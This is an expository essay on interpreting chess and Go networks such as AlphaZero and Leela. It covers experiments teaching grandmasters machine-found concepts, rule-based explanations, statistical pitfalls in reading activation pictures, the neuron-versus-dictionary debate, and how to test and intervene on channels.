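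Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but argue that players at this level already look for hidden ideas routinely, so the puzzles would influence them less than they would influence weaker players. That may be true of their search for moves in general, but the score depends on matching AlphaZero's choices in particular, and even a world champion could learn more about those from a dozen solutions. In the experiment with student networks, the networks also improved generally as well as on the concept.

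A fairly small change to the design would have helped show whether the players learned the concepts. In the third phase, each player could also have solved puzzles for a concept that only another player had studied. A larger gain on the studied concepts would point to learning, while equal gains would point to practice or priming. Another group could have studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, as the control students did.

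An experiment outside chess shows how much a control group adds. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) gave people a puzzle in which they collect points by moving through a network. The best strategy is to accept early losses to reach much larger rewards, and a learning program found it within minutes. The team formed 30 populations of five generations, each generation learning from the one before. Half the populations had three machine players in the first generation, and half had only humans.

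In the human-only populations, one of the 600 participants discovered the strategy, so practice alone was rarely enough. In nine of the 15 populations that began with machines, human players used it in every later generation. When Brinkmann and colleagues asked participants to describe their approach, about 30 to 50 per cent of those in the populations with machines mentioned accepting losses on purpose, so many of them had understood the strategy instead of only copying moves. The strategy is much simpler than anything in the grandmaster study, and we can't infer from this result whether people can learn the chess concepts.

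### Did the players learn the direction?

The direction v gives a number for any position, and a puzzle counts as an example because that number is higher along AlphaZero's line than along the rejected one. The players never learned about the number, and the study scored only their moves. They could have found the right move for a reason unrelated to v, or recognised the idea but miscalculated and chosen the wrong move.

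*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more direct test: whether a person can predict a machine concept on new examples. For the chess study, this would mean showing a grandmaster two lines from an unfamiliar position and asking which has the higher v. A player who reliably answered correctly would have learned something about the direction, even if they couldn't put it into words. Including lines that AlphaZero rates as equally good would prevent the player from simply picking the better one.

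It is also uncertain whether each direction represents a single idea. Schut and colleagues look for one concept per plan, but acknowledge that a plan may involve several and that their method would miss ideas that don't correspond to a direction. The players had a fixed amount of time, and they might have learned more if they had been able to try their own moves against AlphaZero and see why it rejected them. Lomasov and colleagues point out that the analysis covers only standard chess, so it doesn't show whether the concepts carry over to variants such as Chess960.

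According to the journal article's abstract, the work shows that machine-guided discovery and teaching are possible at the highest human level. The discussion section describes the study as a proof of concept and says a larger one is needed before drawing statistical conclusions. The evidence fits this more cautious account better. Both networks and grandmasters did better after studying the positions the method found, which supports the claim that the positions are instructive but leaves open whether the grandmasters acquired new concepts.

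### Learning from Go programs without opening them

Professional Go has a longer record of people learning from machines. A 2023 study by Shin and colleagues found that human play has improved since superhuman programs appeared, as Marc Lanctot, who worked on AlphaGo, mentions in *AI Finds A Way* (2026).

In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (October 2026) examined professional games from 1980 to 2026. They measured how strongly the fights in different parts of the board depend on one another, which they call tension. They added stones at random points and used KataGo's ownership map to see which groups and contested areas changed together. Tension rose over the period and peaked in 2016–2019, just after AlphaGo's breakthrough. Professionals since 2016 are closer to Leela Zero on this measure than earlier professionals were.

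Cerioli and colleagues interpret this as players adapting to AI. The rise began around 2008, which they connect with early programs that used tree search, such as Crazy Stone. But those programs were still much weaker than professionals, so professionals probably didn't learn much from them. The later surge fits the researchers' explanation better, although a historical record can't separate the influence of AI from other changes in how professionals train.

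None of this required looking inside a network, because players had the programs' games and the move displays in analysis software. To justify the extra effort, searching the activations would have to teach people something they couldn't learn as easily from the games and displays.

### Ideas written as rules

Press and Golubev took the opposite approach to Schut's team in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (October 2026). Their method, BinProp, uses language models to propose concepts instead of reading activations. Each concept is a short computer program that returns yes or no for any position. BinProp keeps a concept if it holds more often in winning positions than in losing ones and doesn't overlap too much with the concepts it already has.

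To explain a move, BinProp picks rules that hold after the better move but not after a weaker one. The test uses 24 new positions in three groups of eight:

- positions that follow the better move and keep its advantage
- positions that follow the weaker move
- positions that begin with the better move but lose the advantage through a later mistake

A rule's score is its accuracy on the group where it does worst. The third group filters out accidental details such as "Black has a pawn on d6", which may be true throughout the better line without explaining why it is better. The concepts in the grandmaster study were not tested this way because nobody could write them down.

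With BinProp, the average score for Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from 3.1 to 29.6 per cent in chess and from 15.9 to 31.4 per cent in Go. Fifteen titled chess players compared explanations produced with and without BinProp, and preferred those produced with it in 59.9 per cent of 232 choices. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 48.5 to 70.9 per cent, so the preference could be due to chance.

Most of the rules it finds are familiar, such as having more material or the bishop pair. A few are odd. One, from the model Opus 5, holds when the share of legal moves that risk losing the moved piece is at least 12 percentage points higher for the opponent. Players may have a vague sense of this when they call a position difficult to play, but they don't usually count such moves. Press and Golubev don't test whether any rule is new to humans, and a rule that predicts an engine's evaluation needn't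 resemble anything the engine computes.

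## When can a picture be trusted as evidence?

BinProp's rules are true or false in any position, so a program can score them. A coloured board needs a person to interpret it, and people easily see patterns that aren't there. Even so, several findings in this field began with someone looking at a picture. McGrath and colleagues looked at the boards and found that the worst overestimates for White by the probe for Stockfish's score all come from positions where Black's queen can be captured, which can't be seen from the probe's r-squared. Wu noticed what seemed to be a map of territory in a network trained only to predict moves.

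A picture can show something that nobody thought to measure, whereas a probe can find only the concept it was trained on. Pictures also make some faults easy to spot, such as a dictionary feature that responds mostly to the corner square a1. That fault hardly changes the average error, but it is obvious from the boards the feature responds to. Board games suit this work unusually well because the rules determine what a correct picture should show for many ideas, and millions of players can check it.

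In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) agree that intuition is the right place to start but complain that researchers too often stop there. A striking picture can give people a strong feeling of understanding even if it misrepresents the network. They advise being more sceptical the more intuitive a picture feels.

Suppose a picture suggests that a channel marks weak pawns. The picture alone can't show that the channel does mark them, that it does nothing else, or that the network uses it to choose moves.

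### Fourteen matches by accident

If a picture of an AlphaZero factor had a 2 per cent chance of resembling a familiar chess idea by accident, about 14 of the 720 factors would look meaningful even if none were. The 2 per cent is hypothetical, and nobody has measured the real rate. But small chances add up, because a viewer compares each picture with many ideas. If the chance of an accidental match with each idea were one in 5,000, a viewer who knew 100 ideas would find a match for about 2 per cent of the pictures.

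Suppose that 30 of the 720 factors represent familiar ideas and their pictures show it. The other 690 would add about 14 accidental matches, so nearly a third of the 44 promising pictures would be accidents. If each accidental match had a 2 per cent chance of recurring in new positions, we would expect only 0.3 of the 14 to remain after checking those positions.

The risk of misreading a picture is greater with a loose description such as "good moves", which could fit many coloured squares, than with an exact one such as a map of diagonal moves.

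Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare this problem to a 2009 brain-imaging experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for them. Méloux and colleagues point out that probes, sparse dictionaries and even causal analyses can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, and they recommend testing each finding against a specific alternative explanation.

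Deciding which pictures to show before looking at them also helps. For the capturable queens, McGrath's team used the first combination of concept, layer and training stage they tried, and chose the outliers with an untuned cut-off. Monroe's team went through features in numerical order. In both cases, readers have a much better idea of what the examples represent than they do with four factors picked from 720.

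### What the strongest examples leave out

Researchers usually name a channel or feature by looking at the positions where it is most active. Suppose a channel has an activation of 1.0 on squares from which a knight can fork two pieces, 0.4 on squares with an isolated pawn, and 0 everywhere else. A sample contains 1,000 fork squares and 50,000 isolated-pawn squares. The 100 strongest examples are all forks, so the channel seems to detect only forks, although 98 per cent of the squares where it is active hold isolated pawns.

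*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports something similar in BERT, a language model from Google. The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer had a different theme in each collection of text. Among questions from the website Quora, they were about the meaning of songs; among Wikipedia passages, they described events on particular dates; and in novels, they were about characters taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Someone who had used only one of these collections would have had a clear and confident interpretation.

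The team then had two people examine sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were the strongest examples or a random selection. The table shows how often both found a pattern:

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both people found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Strongest examples for a random mixture of neurons | 33 | 82% |
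| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Random mixtures of neurons looked as meaningful as single neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues think this is because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. The sentences that activate any mixture most strongly therefore tend to be similar, and people notice what they have in common. Across the four collections of text, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

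Some neurons, however, do have a stable connection with certain words. The team counted how often particular words appeared at five levels of each neuron's activation. For about 1.6 per cent of word-neuron pairs, the frequency rose steadily in all four collections or fell steadily in all four. Chance would produce almost no such pairs.

Collections of chess positions can differ greatly. Puzzles contain far more sacrifices than ordinary games, and endgames have few pieces. Someone who finds a "sacrifice feature" in puzzles should also look at the positions that activate it most strongly in quiet games and in games the program played against itself. They should include positions with medium and weak activations, and make pictures for a few random mixtures of channels for comparison. If chess players find the random mixtures just as meaningful, the original pictures are weak evidence.

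### Is one channel a fair thing to draw?

The fork example raises the question of whether the weaker activations matter. If the network ignored activations below 0.5, it would be reasonable to call the channel a fork detector. Language model researchers have been arguing about this since October 2026. They study neurons, which in their usage are the numbers computed inside a feed-forward step.

The standard view had been that neurons are the wrong thing to study. Anthropic (2023) argued that many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs, and gave the example of a neuron in an image network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Lin and colleagues took the same view of Leela's transformer, so they trained dictionaries for it.

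Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, had helped to establish this view. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the evidence for it had been misread. The cat-and-car neuron, for example, responds to a V shape found in both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs. These figures are preliminary and depend on how many weak activations one includes. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

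A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested some of this more formally. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in another Qwen model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent. Tigges and colleagues also wrote descriptions of neurons and gave them to a second model, which could distinguish passages that a neuron would respond to from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. It could also write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

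Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what a neuron adds to the output instead of what activates it. They describe a neuron that responds both to the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to a question about the Gospel whose author is John. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer. Earlier that year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as dictionary features.

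Critics think Cammarata's essay goes too far. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers can so far explain less than 0.01 per cent of what goes on inside the best models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the removal test on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needs for each token falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed grows about twentyfold. Anyone following one prediction in the largest model would therefore have more neurons to read, even if each had a clear meaning.

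None of these studies examined a chess or Go program, and the units they studied differ slightly from those in McGrath's pictures. The pictures show AlphaZero's channels at the end of each residual block, after the block has added its result to the running total. A language model's neuron is most like a channel between the two convolutions inside the block, and the pictures don't include those channels.

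AlphaZero's design gives a separate reason to expect single channels to matter. At the end of every block, the network sets negative totals in each channel to zero. If two channels have totals of 3 and −2, the next block receives 3 and 0. A fact stored in the difference between two channels would lose part of its signal, so training may favour storing it in a single channel. Leela's transformers don't apply this step to their running total, so this argument doesn't support drawing single channels in Leela.

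The most direct comparison for a chess transformer still favours dictionaries. Lin's three players found the transcoder's features much more consistent than neurons. But they rated only the squares where a neuron was active, and that kind of evidence would make the "John" neuron look incoherent too. The comparison would be worth repeating with each neuron's effect on the moves. A neuron that responds to both a pinned knight and an undefended rook might make sense if it always makes capturing the piece more likely.

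A unit that produces a clear picture also needn't be important to the network. Leavitt and Morcos describe training networks with a penalty on units that specialise in one class of input. The networks did about as well without such units, and sometimes better. Someone who draws only specialised units may therefore be drawing parts the network could do without.

### Tests in order of strength

Leavitt and Morcos recommend turning an intuition into a claim that an experiment could refute. "Channel 40 is important for attacking play" is too vague to refute. "Channel 40 is active near exposed kings" is testable, but it doesn't describe how the network uses the channel. A better claim is that switching off channel 40 will make the network solve fewer attacking puzzles. A stronger version would also predict that performance will drop most on the puzzles where the channel was most active, hardly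 change in quiet endgames, and drop more than it would if other channels of similar strength were switched off.

The usual tests differ in which mistakes they can catch:

| Test | Mistake it can catch | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Look at fresh positions | The first boards matched by luck | Another property may nearly always accompany the named one |
| Write a rule and measure precision and recall | The unit has other uses, or the name is too broad | The rule may match something else that is common in ordinary games |
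| Predict the result for new positions before looking | The name fits only pictures already seen | The network may not use the information |
| Change the activations and compare with a control | The information is present but has no effect | The change may have side effects, or another part may compensate |

Testing an interpretation on new positions is the weakest check because they usually contain the same correlations as the old ones. For example, a researcher may mistake a channel that responds to a castled king for one that detects knights on f3. Another thousand grandmaster games won't correct the mistake, because the two features often appear together.

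Researchers who test a written rule have to count its failures as well as its successes. In the fork example, the rule "a knight can fork from here" has a recall of 100 per cent but a precision of only 2 per cent, so the detector fails even though its strongest examples all fit the rule. The result also depends on the threshold, since counting only activations above 0.5 would raise the precision to 100 per cent.

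Precision also has to be compared with what chance would give. One of Lin's features is active only on squares of the same colour as the player's own king, which gives it a precision of 100 per cent. Since half the board has that colour, a feature active on random squares would score 50 per cent. A precision of 100 per cent is far more impressive for a knight detector, because the opponent's knights normally occupy at most two of the 64 squares. The colour feature's recall is only 8.6 per cent, so it must respond to something narrower than square colour. It might, for instance, follow a bishop that moves on those squares.

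A chess player can test an explanation by composing positions for which it and a rival explanation predict different activations. For the supposed knight detector, one could put a knight on f3 with the king still on e1, then a king on g1 with no knight on f3, and write down the expected activations before running the network. Tigges's team did the equivalent when they generated text to activate a neuron. If a composed position produced a higher activation than any position in a large database, that would strongly support the description.

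Players can also test a feature's name without writing a rule. They see the name and two coloured boards, one from the named feature and one from another, and pick the board they think the name describes. Someone guessing would get at least 15 out of 20 right only about 2 per cent of the time.

This order is only a guide. Du predicted from the weights that rotating a Go board would change the probability of passing, which is better evidence than switching off a channel and finding that the program plays somewhat worse. The most convincing experiments combine the tests by predicting which moves an intervention will affect, and by how much, before running it. Du's patch of channel 118 was convincing partly because it changed a specific ladder move.

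### How interventions go wrong

Changing only one concept on the board is often impossible. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen pinned to its own king. If we move the queen to safety, the king is in check, so we can't compare two positions that differ only in whether the queen can be captured. Changing the network's activations instead avoids this problem, but may leave the network in a state that no real position produces.

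AlphaZero's network limits its activations to between 0 and 15. If a researcher doubles an activation of 12, the next convolution receives 24, which never occurred in training. Setting a channel to 0 to remove its signal can also create an unnatural input, for example if the channel is always between 4 and 6 in real games. Replacing the channel's value with its average, or with its value from another real position, is usually safer.

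Activations that are each within their normal range can still form a combination that no real position would produce. For example, copying the activations that represent a check from one board to another could give later layers a signal that the king is in check when no piece attacks it. If the network's move then changes, this contradiction may be the cause. A useful control is to copy activations of similar size that are unrelated to the king.

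Steering is also difficult because a direction's effect can depend on its strength. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one direction that makes a language model perform four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also found two directions that each produce one task but together produce an unrelated third. These directions were trained to have such effects, so they show that the effects are possible but not how often they occur with chess features. Still, a researcher who has reversed a feature at only one strength should repeat the experiment at several others before naming the feature by its effect.

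The opposite mistake is to conclude that a part doesn't matter because removing it changes nothing. Suppose two channels both mark a square that a rook defends, each with an activation of 3, and a later layer uses the larger of the two. Removing either channel still leaves the later layer with 3, and only removing both changes it to 0. Tests that remove one channel at a time would miss the network's entire record of the defence.

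Such backups seem to be common in language models. Leavitt and Morcos cite a study in which removing a well-known "sentiment neuron" barely affected the network's ability to recognise sentiment. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. Testing channels in groups helps, but a layer with 256 channels has 32,640 pairs, so researchers need some idea of which parts might do the same job. Pictures are a good way to find candidates.

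### One network, without its search

Even a correct explanation of an activation may not explain the move AlphaZero plays, because the move also depends on search. McGrath and colleagues excluded search so that they could study the network's immediate assessment of a position.

Suppose the policy gives a sacrifice a probability of 60 per cent, but the search finds a refutation and AlphaZero plays a quiet move instead. A picture of the starting position might show correctly why the sacrifice looked attractive. To explain the final choice, we would also need the position where the sacrifice's value fell. We could follow the most visited replies to both moves and draw the activations where the two lines begin to differ. McGrath and colleagues suggest that something like DecodeChess could help explain the search. DecodeChess explains positions in terms of chess concepts, but uses a concept only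 if an extensive search shows that it affects the game.

Findings about how common concepts develop are safer to generalise than a single network's preferred moves. When McGrath's team repeated the concept probes on a second AlphaZero training run, the concepts developed in much the same way, but their four networks differed sharply in their preferred reply to the Ruy Lopez.

Two programs can both play well and still give different results if their networks are designed differently. Nearly all the evidence for look-ahead comes from one Leela transformer, so it doesn't establish whether AlphaZero's convolutional network also looks ahead. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the interventions on a convolutional network, starting with a new search for the relevant channels.
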